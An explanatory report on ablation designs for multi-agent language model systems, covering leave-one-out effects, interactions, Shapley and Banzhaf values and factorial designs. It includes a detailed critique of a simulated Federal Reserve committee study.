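# Ablation designs for multi-agent language model systems: measuring what inputs, peer outputs and stances contribute

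## Committees of language models and the idea of ablation

In an ablation, a researcher removes one part of a system, runs the system again and compares the results. Researchers now use this method to study groups of language models that make decisions together, such as forecasting whether a central bank will raise interest rates or answering a question from government statistics. Each model in the group reads some material, may be assigned a point of view and often sees the other models' answers. Removing these one at a time can help show how each contributed to a good or bad decision, but it can easily give misleading results.

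A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, draws one, appends it and repeats. An agent is one call to such a model, or a series of calls, with its own role, prompt and access to information. Two agents can run on the same model and differ only in their prompts. One prompt might describe a cautious economist and the other a critic. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that designers normally write these profiles themselves rather than have a model generate them. Some agents can also use a web browser or run code, but in general they communicate with each other only through text. An experimenter can therefore delete or rewrite a message between two agents without changing the models.

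### From several answers to one

In the simplest committee, a majority vote, every agent answers the same question without seeing the others' answers, and the most common answer is chosen. Voting helps because independent mistakes partly cancel. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of seven agents picks the right one with probability 0.6. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.71. If all seven run on one model and are always wrong on the same questions, the majority is right with probability 0.6, the same as a single agent.

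Debate adds rounds in which agents can revise their answers. The agents first answer alone, and in each later round every agent reads the answers from the previous round, with or without the reasons for them. An answer that one agent shows to another is a peer output. Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, built a committee of this kind to imitate the rate-setters of the US Federal Reserve. Their debate stops as soon as all agents agree. If the agents still disagree after the last permitted round, the committee adopts the answer with the most supporters. In other designs, a separate agent, called a judge, chooses the final answer. Nearly all the systems in Tillmann's review cap the number of rounds, since the agents might otherwise never finish. In one of those systems, an agent that gives the same answer twice leaves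 the conversation. Stopping rules complicate an ablation because removing one component can shorten or lengthen the debate, which changes what every remaining agent reads.

A committee can also work without voting. In some systems, an agent called the orchestrator coordinates the others by assigning parts of the work to specialists. *PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) describes one such system, which answers questions about public datasets. If a user asks how many adults in the US have high blood pressure, the first specialist proposes exact terms (people aged 18 and older, diagnosed hypertension at 140/90 or above) and asks the user to confirm them. The second finds a suitable dataset and describes its contents, the third writes and runs code to analyse it, and the fourth writes the report. The orchestrator passes results between stages, checks them and requests another attempt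 when something fails.

The effect of removing an agent depends on the arrangement. If an experimenter removes one of seven voters, the other six can still do the same job, but without the agent that finds the dataset, the analyst has nothing to analyse unless the experimenter supplies a substitute. Tillmann describes the common way to draw these systems, as a graph in which each agent is a point and an arrow shows that one agent's output is visible to another. Independent voters have no arrows between them, debaters have arrows in every direction, and PublicAgent's specialists nearly form a chain. An experimenter can delete a point, an arrow, or the material that reaches a point from outside.

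### Why the same committee can answer differently

A language model draws its words at random, so the same agent with the same prompt may answer "raise" in one run and "hold" in the next. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable word; at 1, it draws words in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. Takano and colleagues set it to 1 to get more varied debates. Debate can amplify the variation, because a different answer in the opening round changes what every agent reads in the next.

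A vote reduces this randomness but does not remove it. If each of the seven independent agents answers "hold" to one question with probability 0.6 and "raise" otherwise, the committee decides "hold" in 71% of runs, and two runs of the same committee on that question disagree about 41% of the time. An experimenter who ran the full system once, removed a component, ran it again and saw a different decision would have learned almost nothing about that component's effect. This report therefore distinguishes a case, which is one question or decision, from a run, which is one execution of the system on that case.

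### Notation

Takano and colleagues also supply a notation that fits most of these systems. Let x be the text an agent reads and v the figures it receives, such as recent inflation and unemployment rates. Let Z be the peer outputs of the previous round, and θ (theta) the agent's stance, meaning its leaning before it weighs the case. Agent i then draws its next answer from a probability distribution that depends on all four:

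zᵢ ~ P(z | x, v, Z, θᵢ)

Z is empty in the first round. After that, it holds every agent's latest answer, including agent i's own. The original formula also includes φ, the fixed parameters of the agent's model, and sums over θ as a hidden variable. The shorter form above omits φ and shows θ explicitly. It suits several kinds of experiment, because a designer may write a stance into the prompt, or researchers may infer it from the agent's behaviour with a statistical model or look for it in the network's internal activity.

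Each term to the right of the bar is a component that an experimenter can switch off or replace. A whole agent is a component too, and removing it also removes its contribution to every other agent's Z.

Now let S be a combination, that is, a set of components that are present together. Write f(S) for the system's expected score when only the components in S are present. "Expected" means averaged over runs and over cases. The score is whatever target metric the experimenter has chosen, for instance the share of correct decisions or the cost of reaching them. The full system, with every component in place, scores f(all). The leave-one-out effect of a component c is the difference

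f(all) − f(all without c)

If a committee decides 70% of cases correctly with all its components and 55% without the text, the leave-one-out effect of the text is 15 percentage points. When accuracy is the score, a negative effect means the committee does better without the component.

The measured effect of removing component c depends on what takes its place, which may be a gap in the prompt, a placeholder, the text from some other case or, for a whole agent, a different model. The formula also considers removal from the full system only. If the text and the figures both show that inflation is rising, removing either may leave performance unchanged even though removing both would greatly reduce it. One way to account for such interactions is to use Shapley values, which average a component's effect over every order in which the components could be added, but this requires testing many more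 combinations. Seven components can form 128 combinations, and leave-one-out needs only eight of them, which largely explains its popularity.

### Where ablation comes from

Ablation began as surgery. In the early nineteenth century the French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains to see what abilities they lost. Animals lost coordination and balance when he removed the cerebellum, and motor function and judgment when he removed the cerebrum. According to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, the instruments of the day were too crude for precise lesions, and Flourens found no specific deficits from small ones. He therefore removed larger parts and concluded that cognitive functions are spread throughout the cerebrum. Later neurologists found much more specialisation, which is hard to detect when only large parts are removed.

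His contemporary Franz Joseph Gall, best known for the mistaken belief that bumps on the skull reveal character, made a good criticism of Flourens. "How can we remove one part, without involving the neighboring portions", he asked in a passage reproduced in *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*. He also denied that losing a function after an injury proves the injured part solely responsible for it, and noted that one part may serve a general function as well as a special one. These objections also apply to committees of language models. Removing an agent from a debate removes its vote, the arguments that others would have read, and any information that only it had, and a drop in accuracy does not show which of these losses caused it.

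The word "ablation" entered artificial intelligence through speech recognition. Allen Newell, a founder of AI, used it in a 1974 tutorial on speech understanding systems. Engineers had designed every part of these programs but could not tell how much each one contributed. Removing a part would reveal its contribution, provided the program degraded gracefully, meaning that it still worked, though less well, without that part. For programs that stopped working when a part was removed, researchers later suggested replacing a sophisticated part with a simpler one.

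Speech systems of the 1970s had much in common with today's committees. *The Hearsay Speech Understanding System* (Reddy, Erman and colleagues, 1973) describes Hearsay, which had separate modules for sound, syntax and meaning. The modules proposed and tested guesses about what a speaker had said, and communicated through a shared store called a blackboard. When the talk was about chess, the meaning module used the position on the board to reject senseless interpretations. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy noted that users of the successor system, Hearsay-II, could remove such modules to test their effectiveness. But a designer faced 10 to 15 decisions with 3 to 10 options each, which by his estimate made between a million and a hundred million possible systems. Because the decisions interacted, nobody could evaluate one of them apart from the whole system.

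Machine learning researchers later began using ablation in a way closer to its origins in neurology. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, damaged two image-recognition networks to study how they had organised what they had learned, then retrained them to see how well they recovered. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside a network, now ablate parts of it in several ways. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists the common ones: setting the part's activity to zero, setting it to its average, adding random noise, or replacing it with the activity that a different input produces.

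Researchers now use the word "ablation" loosely. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) observes that they apply it to a wide range of experiments meant to demonstrate better performance or efficiency, and that they often run these experiments to justify a design choice after the fact. This matters when reading ablation tables, because people who have built a new module usually hope that removing it will lower performance.

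### Three questions in one

The question "What did this component contribute?" can mean at least three things, and an experiment that answers it in one sense may be useless for the others.

Developers mostly want to know whether a component improves accuracy. Every agent and every round costs money, so a component that adds nothing should be removed. Seven agents debating for ten rounds, for example, make seventy model calls for a single decision. Montazeri and colleagues removed their specialist agents to test whether each was useful. The agents that found and analysed data were useful fairly consistently across five language models, while the value of the other two depended more on the model. This kind of test requires a set of cases with known right answers.

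A component can change decisions without changing overall accuracy. Removing the text might alter 20 decisions out of 100, beyond the changes expected by chance. If the text had corrected 8 wrong answers, made 8 right answers wrong, and replaced 4 wrong answers with other wrong ones, its leave-one-out effect on accuracy would be zero, even though it had changed a fifth of the decisions. An auditor may care more about those changes than about accuracy. If a bank states that its lending committee ignores an applicant's postcode, the auditor can delete the postcode and count how many decisions change, without knowing which loans the bank should have granted. A count near zero is weaker evidence for the bank's claim than it seems, because the applicant's address history may reveal the same information.

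A regulator handling a complaint, or a manager who has to answer for a refusal, needs to know what was responsible for that particular decision. Average effects can't settle this, because a text that helps in most cases may have misled the committee in this one. Leave-one-out ablation can also fail badly on a single decision. Suppose seven agents vote independently, five to two, to refuse an application. Removing any one of the five still leaves a four-to-two vote to refuse, so leave-one-out gives each of them an effect of zero, even though the five together made the decision.

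## An ablation of a simulated Federal Reserve committee

Takano and colleagues removed every kind of component in the notation above from their simulated committee: text, figures, peer outputs and stances. They published their prompts and vote counts, so readers can check most of their conclusions. Some are well supported, but one contradicts the votes, and another relies on a comparison that removes two components at once.

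### The committee and its task

The Federal Open Market Committee sets the main interest rate of the United States. Its twelve voting members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and five presidents of regional reserve banks, and it meets eight times a year. Commentators call members who worry most about inflation and favour higher rates hawks, and those who worry more about jobs and growth doves. Two weeks before each meeting, the Federal Reserve publishes the Beige Book, in which its twelve regional banks summarise interviews with local businesses.

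The simulated committee has seven agents, all run on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024. Each agent's prompt states its stance in one sentence. The strong hawk supports aggressive rate rises, while the moderate hawk wants to tighten but worries about the risk of a downturn. A strong and a moderate dove mirror them, and the other three agents are neutral. In the experiment, this sentence serves as the hidden stance variable from the study's lemmas.

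The agents predict whether the real committee will raise, hold or lower the rate. Their prompts contain the month, the Beige Book's summary sentences on economic activity, the past three months of unemployment and inflation figures, and the last two rate decisions. Each agent answers Raise, Hold or Lower with a short justification. From the second round on, each agent receives all the original material again, along with every agent's latest answer, justification and stance. The debate can last up to ten rounds.

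There were about 200 meetings to choose from between 2000 and 2025. The researchers drew 60, of which 15 ended in a rise, 30 in no change and 15 in a cut. (They describe the data as running to December 2025, although Takano and colleagues submitted the study on 4 November of that year.)

Every prompt in every condition also includes a reminder that Hold "is not necessarily always the best approach", so the experiment cannot show how strongly the agents would lean towards Hold without the reminder.

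### What the ablated prompts leave in

To remove the Beige Book, the researchers deleted its text and its mention in the sentence that lists the inputs, without replacing them. The edit left a stray "beige", so the first-round prompt listed "beige associated macroeconomic numerical data" as an input. They removed the economic indicators and the rate history in the same way, one at a time, and reran the debates.

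Every version included the month. GPT-4o-mini was trained on text covering most of these years, so a date alone may be enough for it to reproduce the state of the economy at the time, or even the decision itself. A committee without the Beige Book may therefore still have much of the information in it. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) later simulated the same committee in *FOMC In Silico*. They found similar accuracy for meetings before and after the end of their model's training data, which is evidence against memory as the explanation of their results. Takano and colleagues report no such comparison.

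The study scored the condition without debate by counting the votes in the opening answers from the full system's debates, so it needed no new runs. This is a good design because both conditions start from the same 420 answers (seven agents, 60 meetings), and a lucky opening round cannot favour one of them. The other ablations needed fresh runs at temperature 1, so their scores would shift somewhat on a repeat. The study gives one score per condition and no error margins.

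Removing the debate removes more than access to peer outputs, because in later rounds an agent also sees its own previous answer and can reconsider the evidence. Agents that reconsidered alone might recover part of whatever the debate adds.

In the study's "Remove Belief" condition, seven agents received identical prompts without a stance, answered once and voted. They never saw each other's answers, so the condition removed both the stances and the debate.

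### The scores

Takano and colleagues compare the versions by macro F1. For one label, say Lower, precision is the share of the committee's Lower predictions that came true, and recall is the share of actual cuts that it predicted. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the 15 cuts count as much as the 30 meetings without a change. Precision and recall in the table below are also averages over the three labels.

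| Version | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.549 | 0.467 | 0.476 | |
| No rate history | 0.535 | 0.456 | 0.464 | −0.012 |
| No debate | 0.543 | 0.422 | 0.415 | −0.061 |
| No stances and no debate | 0.514 | 0.411 | 0.399 | −0.077 |
| No Beige Book | 0.399 | 0.422 | 0.385 | −0.091 |

The researchers report that removing the indicators also lowered F1. They describe the Beige Book as especially important, and removing it lowered F1 the most. This was mainly because precision fell. Removing the Beige Book lowered recall no more than removing the debate did, and recall was lowest in the version without stances or debate.

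### Thirty-one meetings out of sixty

A macro F1 of 0.476 is hard to picture. The study also gives the counts behind it for the full system:

| Actual decision | Predicted Raise | Predicted Hold | Predicted Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Hold | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Lower | 0 | 11 | 4 |

The committee was right in 31 of 60 meetings (7 rises, 20 holds and 4 cuts). A program that always answered Hold would have been right in 30.

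Macro F1 separates the full system from the always-Hold program much more clearly. The always-Hold program never predicts a rise or a cut, so it scores zero on two labels and 0.667 on the third, an average of 0.222. That score is very easy to beat, so a better baseline is to assign the committee's own 15 Raise, 39 Hold and 6 Lower predictions to the meetings at random. This would give about 25 right answers and a macro F1 of about 0.32. The full system clearly scores higher than that, though it still missed 11 of the 15 cuts.

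Two corners of the table are empty because the committee never predicted a rise when the Federal Reserve cut rates, or a cut when it raised them. This is better evidence that the committee's predictions were better than chance. Assigning the same predictions to meetings at random would produce about five such reversals on average, and would produce none less than 1% of the time. The counts support Takano and colleagues' conclusion that their inputs constrain the direction of policy reasonably well, although the model may have memorized some outcomes.

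The paper has no such table for the ablated versions. The last three rows here give counts for three of them, reconstructed from the published precision, recall and F1. These counts reproduce all nine scores to the third decimal, but other counts may fit too. Each cell gives the number of correct predictions, then the number of predictions.

| Version | Raise | Hold | Lower | Meetings right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
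| Full system | 7 of 15 | 20 of 39 | 4 of 6 | 31 |
| No rate history | 7 of 16 | 19 of 38 | 4 of 6 | 30 |
| No debate | 6 of 13 | 22 of 44 | 2 of 3 | 30 |
| No stances and no debate | 7 of 18 | 19 of 39 | 2 of 3 | 28 |

On these counts, the committee correctly predicted two more cuts and one more rise with debate, but two fewer holds, so it got one more meeting right overall. Macro F1 still increased by 0.061, because the committee predicted so few cuts that each correct one had a large effect on the score. The two extra cuts account for 0.053 of the increase.

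The full system's table shows the same sensitivity. If the system had answered Lower instead of Hold at one of the 11 cuts it missed, its macro F1 would have risen by 0.027, more than twice the measured effect of the rate history.

The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two components. Adding stances to the opening vote raises macro F1 by 0.016, and adding debate on top raises it by another 0.061. When the metric is the number of meetings predicted correctly, stances add two and debate adds one. Macro F1 is a sensible choice for someone who cares about catching rate changes, but a reader who sees "accuracy" in the study's abstract might well think of the number of correct meetings.

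Debate also took at least 2,184 model calls, against 420 for the opening vote alone. The minimum follows from the study's list of votes by stance. After debate, the moderate dove voted Raise at only 3 meetings, the moderate hawk never voted Lower, and the strong hawk voted Hold 29 times. The agents can therefore have reached unanimous agreement in at most 32 of the 60 debates, so at least 28 went the full ten rounds and were decided by counting votes.

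### The missing fourth condition

The 0.077 between the full system and the version labelled "Remove Belief" looks like the leave-one-out effect of the stances. It is the effect of stances and debate together. To separate two components, an experimenter needs four conditions, and the study has three:

| | No debate | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| No stances | 0.399 | never run |
| Stances | 0.415 | 0.476 |

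Stances add 0.016 in the left-hand column, which is the fair comparison for them because both versions answer once and vote, and only the stance sentence differs. The fair comparison for debate is in the bottom row, where the agents have stances and debate adds 0.061.

Neither comparison measures the effect of stances in a debate, which is how the full system uses them. If x is the missing score for debate without stances, the effect of stances among debating agents is 0.476 − x, and the effect of debate among agents without stances is x − 0.399. These add up to 0.077 whatever x is, so the published scores are not enough to work out how much of that total comes from each.

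If x were 0.476, stances would contribute nothing once the agents debate, and a designer could remove them. If x were 0.460, stances and debate would each add the same amount with or without the other. If x were 0.399, debate would help only when the agents have different stances, which would support the framework's premise that a committee gains from working through real differences of view. All three values fit the data. Agents with identical prompts can still disagree at temperature 1, so they might still have something to debate.

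The missing run would have cost little, since sixty meetings with seven agents and ten rounds need at most 4,200 calls to a small model. Takano and colleagues mention in their discussion that the ablated version involved no debate, but their conclusion describes it only as the version that removes the beliefs.

### Did debate weaken the lean towards Hold?

The study also concludes that debate lessens a strong bias towards Hold that the agents show when they do not interact. The votes of the individual agents point the other way:

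| | Raise | Hold | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stances, no debate | 111 | 280 | 29 |
| Stances, before debate | 135 | 234 | 51 |
| Stances, after debate | 96 | 296 | 28 |
| If every vote were right | 105 | 210 | 105 |

Adding stances made the votes more varied and lowered the share of Hold votes from 67% to 56%. Debate then raised that share to 70%.

A misprint may have contributed to the mistake. In the study's table of vote changes, the rows are labelled as votes after debate and the columns as votes before. But the rows add up to 135, 234 and 51, the totals before debate, and the columns add up to 96, 296 and 28, the totals after it, so the labels appear to be swapped. A reader who trusts them would conclude that Hold fell from 296 votes to 234.

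With the labels exchanged, the table shows that agents ended on a different label from the one they started with in 96 of 420 cases. Of these changes, 55 were from Raise to Hold, 24 were from Lower to Hold, and only 17 were from Hold to another label. No agent that started with Raise ended on Lower, or the reverse.

Raise votes fell much more among the doves than among the hawks. The two hawks cast 60 Raise votes before debate and 58 after it, while the two doves went from 30 to 7. The strong dove's prompt tells it to support rate cuts actively, yet in the opening round it chose Raise 15 times and Lower 13 times. After the debate it chose Raise 4 times and Lower 10 times. The agents therefore drifted towards Hold, but their Raise votes also matched their stances better. The later prompts may help explain this, since they repeat an agent's own stance and show everyone else's.

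The researchers' claim may be true of the committee's decisions, but the study uses only votes as evidence, and the votes contradict it. On the reconstructed counts, the committee decided Hold at 44 meetings before debate and at 39 after it. Hold decisions can fall even when Hold votes rise. Suppose two committees each start with four votes for Hold and three for Raise. After debate, one votes four to three for Raise and the other votes unanimously for Hold. Hold votes have risen from eight to ten, while Hold decisions have fallen from two to one.

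### The meetings they chose

Removing the last two rate decisions lowered macro F1 by only 0.012, or one meeting on the reconstructed counts. Past decisions still help predict the next one, because the Federal Reserve tends to make the same decision many times in a row. For example, it kept its rate near zero from the end of 2008 until the end of 2015, so predicting a repeat of the previous decision would have been right at meeting after meeting.

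Takano and colleagues considered such stretches too easy and left them out. According to their rule, they excluded any meeting whose decision matched the one before it or the one after it. In a sample like that, "same as last time" is always wrong. The year 2018 shows what it would look like. Seok, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *MiniFed*, simulated that year's eight meetings with the same small model, and their table of the real decisions alternates between holding and raising from January to December. (Their committee matched six of the eight.)

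However, the researchers cannot have applied the rule exactly as written. Since 2000 the Federal Reserve has made most of its cuts in runs, as in 2001, 2007–08 and 2019, and very few stood alone, so a strict reading would leave far fewer than 15 cuts to choose from. The researchers probably dropped only the meetings in the middle of a run and kept those at either end, which would fit their description of the sample as "transition points". Repeating the previous decision would then be right at the last meeting of a run but wrong at the first and for every decision that stands alone, so it would be right about half the time at best.

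Either way, the sample removes most of what makes the rate history useful. The history may even mislead an agent, because two rises in a row are good reason to expect a third, and the researchers removed many of the meetings where a third rise occurred. They acknowledge that their selection may partly explain the small effect. The rate history should matter more than it did here to a forecaster who has to predict every meeting.

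The selection of meetings also makes the full system score lower than it might on an ordinary run of meetings. Kazinnik and Sinclair tested their simulation on 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026 and classified 91% of them correctly, against 52% here. Their agents had other inputs, including real-time data and conditions in each district, so the choice of meetings explains only part of the difference. The two percentages should therefore not be used to rank the designs.

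### What the researchers can fairly conclude

Takano and colleagues found that their committee predicted the direction of policy better than chance at turning points, and that its macro F1 was lower without the Beige Book. Debate among agents with different stances also improved on the same agents' opening votes, though most of the improvement comes from two cuts. These findings don't settle whether 60 meetings are enough to expect the same result from a new sample.

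The abstract goes further, stating that the debate-based approach "significantly outperforms standard LLMs-based baselines in prediction accuracy". The study contains no significance test, and its baselines are the ablated versions of the same system. If accuracy means the share of meetings predicted correctly, the reconstructed counts show that the full debate got one more meeting right than the opening vote, which got as many right as a program that always answers Hold.

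## Redundancy, synergy and the limits of removing one component at a time

A leave-one-out experiment shows what a component does when every other component is present. In different company the same component may do more, less or the opposite. To measure this for two components, A and B, an experimenter needs all four conditions, including the one missing from the Federal Reserve study. The interaction is then

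I(A, B) = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none)

Rearranging the terms gives

I(A, B) = [f(AB) − f(B)] − [f(A) − f(none)]

which is A's effect when B is present minus A's effect when B is absent. If the interaction is zero, the two effects simply add up. A positive interaction means that each component is worth more when the other is there. A negative one means that each is worth less, and this can happen for two reasons. The components may supply the same thing, in which case having both is about as good as having either. Or they may disturb each other, in which case having both can be worse than having one.

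### Two committees that look alike

Suppose a committee must decide whether inflation is rising. It can read a text (A) and a table of figures (B), and it scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In one version, either source is enough. In the other, the table lists prices under code numbers that only the text explains, so the committee needs both.

| | Either source is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
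| Score with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Score with one | 1 | 0 |
| Score with both | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of each when added to nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

A developer who relied on the zeros in the left-hand column might delete both sources and ruin the committee's performance. In the right-hand column, the leave-one-out effects add up to 2, although the whole system scores only 1.

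Experimenters can detect both problems by adding one condition that removes the components together, then comparing the loss with the sum of the separate losses. If the joint loss is larger, the components can substitute for each other, and if it is smaller, they depend on each other.

*MAS-KCL* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of removing three language model agents separately and together. The agents adjust a search that works out which school maths skills depend on which others. On the largest of three datasets, removing any one agent raised the error measure by 0.008 to 0.011, but removing all three raised it by 0.112, four times the sum of the separate increases, so the agents mostly covered for one another. On another dataset, the separate increases were 0.035, 0.050 and 0.050, a total of 0.135, but removing all three raised it by only 0.095, so there the agents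 mostly depended on one another. Jiang and colleagues average over the datasets and report that each agent contributes 2 to 3 percentage points, which hides this difference.

*OpenKAGE* (2026), a study of agents that explore the game Minecraft in groups and share what they learn, shows a starker case of dependence. With every component present, 6 of 30 agents obtained obsidian, a material that takes many steps to reach. When the researchers removed any one of three components (the retrieval of past knowledge, the memory layer or the experience layer), no agent obtained it. Leave-one-out would therefore credit each of the three with all six successes, or eighteen in total. The researchers caution that their comparisons do not rule out interactions.

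Components can interfere with each other when their instructions conflict. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that queries databases and gets five attempts at each question. When another model wrote it a plan after a failed attempt, the agent succeeded on 58.8% of questions. When the prompt also contained facts learned from the failure, success fell to 52.9%. In one example, the facts already named the right table, but the plan began with listing all tables, and the agent listed them in four of its five attempts.

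### Sharing credit over every order

In the either-source committee, whichever source is added first, text or figures, gets all the credit, and the other gets none. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) makes the same point about experiments that change two things at once. When the two changes interact, the split of the total gain between them depends on which intermediate condition is chosen.

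The Shapley value settles the matter by averaging over every order. For a system with k components, the value of component c is

φ(c) = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ f(S with c) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every combination S that lacks c, and |S| is the number of components in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the components in which exactly those in S come before c. The second bracket is the effect of adding c to S.

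Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only formula that meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to f(all) − f(none).
- **Symmetry:** two components that have the same effect on every combination get the same value.
- **Null component:** a component that never changes the score gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if the score is the sum of two other scores, each component's value is the sum of its values for those two.

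The first two conditions, efficiency and symmetry, are enough to explain the ½ in both columns of the table. In both committees the text and the figures are interchangeable and the total is 1, so each must receive one half. With two components, the Shapley value is the average of a component's effect when the other is present and its effect when the other is absent. The interaction is the difference between those two effects, which cannot be calculated from their average.

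The Banzhaf value, which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s to measure voting power, gives every combination equal weight instead:

β(c) = 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ × Σ [ f(S with c) − f(S) ]

The Banzhaf value gives up efficiency, the property that the components' values add up to the system's total gain over having no components. If a system scores 1 with all three of its components and 0 otherwise, each component has a Shapley value of one third but a Banzhaf value of one quarter, because adding it helps in only one of the four combinations of the other two. The Shapley value also gives more weight to the smallest and largest combinations. With five components, adding a component to none of the others and adding it to all of them each have a weight of one fifth in the Shapley value, but only one sixteenth in the Banzhaf value.

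A third quantity, the Harsanyi dividend, measures what a group of components adds beyond everything its smaller subgroups account for. For two components it is the interaction defined above. For three it is

d(ABC) = f(ABC) − f(AB) − f(AC) − f(BC) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C) − f(none)

A component's Shapley value is the sum of its shares when each dividend is divided equally among the members of its group. A three-way dividend is +1 both when the system needs all three components and when any one of them is enough, so its sign is easy to misread. The pairwise dividends distinguish the two cases, since they are 0 in the first case and −1 in the second. In the redundant system, the pairwise dividends subtract the overlap once too often, and the three-way dividend adds it back.

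### Testing every combination, or half of them

These calculations need scores for combinations that leave-one-out never tests. A full factorial design tests every combination. If each of k components can be on or off, there are 2ᵏ combinations, which is 32 for five components, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. Each combination needs enough cases and runs of its own. Statisticians summarise the results by main effects. A component's main effect is the average score with it minus the average score without it, which equals its Banzhaf value.

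The term "main effect" is used in more than one sense. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes it as an average influence, but its formula uses the effect of each factor measured alone. In the either-source committee, the average would be ½ and the effect measured alone would be 1.

Testing every combination soon becomes too expensive if components have more than two settings. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, studied systems that search a collection of documents before answering a question. Eight design choices with two to five options each gave 30,720 combinations, which they estimated would cost more than $600,000 to test. They ran 167 of them, plus 138 smaller ablations, for about $5,200.

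Even so, Levy and colleagues found a good deal of redundancy. The three techniques that most improved the search on their own should together have improved it by 46.6%, but a system with all three improved it by 17.2%. One technique uses a separate model to reorder the search results, and another switches off a step that favours variety among them. They suggest that the reordering already filters out much of what the variety step would have let in. Gains in faithfulness, or whether the documents support the answer, came much closer to adding up, so components can overlap on one metric and much less on another.

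A fractional factorial design saves money by testing only a balanced selection of the possible combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used one to study five changes to the training of small language models. It tested the 16 combinations, half of the total, in which an odd number of changes were switched on. In that half, the settings of any four changes determine the setting of the fifth. The effect of the fifth is therefore mixed, or "aliased", with any effect that arises only when the other four act together, and repeating the runs can't separate the two.

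The same problem affects pairs, because each pair's interaction is mixed with the interaction among the other three changes. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) explains that the usual defence is to assume that interactions among many components are negligible. That is often reasonable, but an experimenter may want to find out whether they are negligible.

One of Sengupta's changes shows why it can be worth testing a component alongside different combinations of others. A gate added to the model's attention layers lowered the prediction error by 0.019 when it was the only change, so a team that tested it alone would have kept it. Averaged over the selected combinations, however, the gate raised the error by 0.002, a difference that could be due to chance.

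*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a half fraction to four additions to a coding agent, testing 8 of 16 combinations. With only four components, this design can't separate one pair's interaction from another's, so if two additions seem to interact, the other two may be responsible. The design gives main effects but no leave-one-out effects, because no two of the eight combinations differ by just one component. Ho and colleagues had to run a further combination to test the system with only its search tool removed, and it did slightly better without the tool.

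*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a factorial design when the budget allows, but argues that a series of single comparisons is usually enough to find the first unsupported claim.

### All 32 combinations of five components

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran the full factorial design for five common additions to a language model agent. All five are parts of a single agent, so nothing here involves messages between agents. Each is a block of text in the agent's prompt, between about 250 and 450 characters long:

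- Planning asks the agent to work out what it still needs to know before each action.
- Tool use lets it search for information and look up keywords.
- Memory asks it to keep track of facts it has confirmed.
- Structured reasoning tells it to set out evidence, gaps and next steps.
- Reflection asks it after each step whether it is getting closer to an answer.

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one article. The F1 score here measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is a different measure from the macro F1 in the Federal Reserve study.

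Because Liu published all 32 scores, readers can calculate the effect of any component alongside any combination of the others. The table below shows these effects for structured reasoning and includes the larger Llama-3.1-70B for comparison. The Shapley value for the 8B model comes from Liu.

| Effect of structured reasoning | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Added to an agent with no components | +0.052 | −0.001 |
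| Added to tool use alone | −0.067 | +0.022 |
| Removed from the full system (leave-one-out) | +0.068 | −0.011 |
| Shapley value | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Banzhaf value | +0.012 | +0.007 |

For the 8B model, someone who tried adding structured reasoning to tool use alone would reject it, but someone who tried removing it from the full set of five components would keep it. Its Shapley and Banzhaf values both indicate that it helps a little on average. The Shapley value is more than twice the Banzhaf value because it gives more weight to the two extreme cases, adding structured reasoning to nothing and adding it to all the other components, both of which are favourable.

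The same scores can be split in half to show what a half fraction would have measured. The estimated main effect of structured reasoning is +0.003 in the 16 combinations with an odd number of components and +0.020 in the 16 with an even number. For tool use, the estimates are +0.158 and +0.165. Either half would have been enough to identify tool use as the dominant component, but not to measure the small effect of structured reasoning reliably.

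Liu's main finding is that the full system, with all five components, does worse than tool use alone. Across ten runs with different random seeds, tool use alone averaged 0.233 and the full system averaged 0.177. Tool use alone scored higher in eight of the ten runs. Liu calls this effect cross-component interference.

The 70B model reversed part of the pattern. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 but raised the 70B model's by the same amount, from 0.369 to 0.441, its best score. The 70B model scored 0.372 with all components, but Liu ran it with only one seed, and the difference between that score and its best was not statistically significant.

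Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with tool use alone and 0.398 with all five components, so the additions made almost no difference. Liu reports that every combination tested on this model scored between 0.395 and 0.398, and that adding memory to one combination lowered the score by 5%. These claims cannot both be right, because a 5% drop would fall well outside that range.

### How much of this is interaction?

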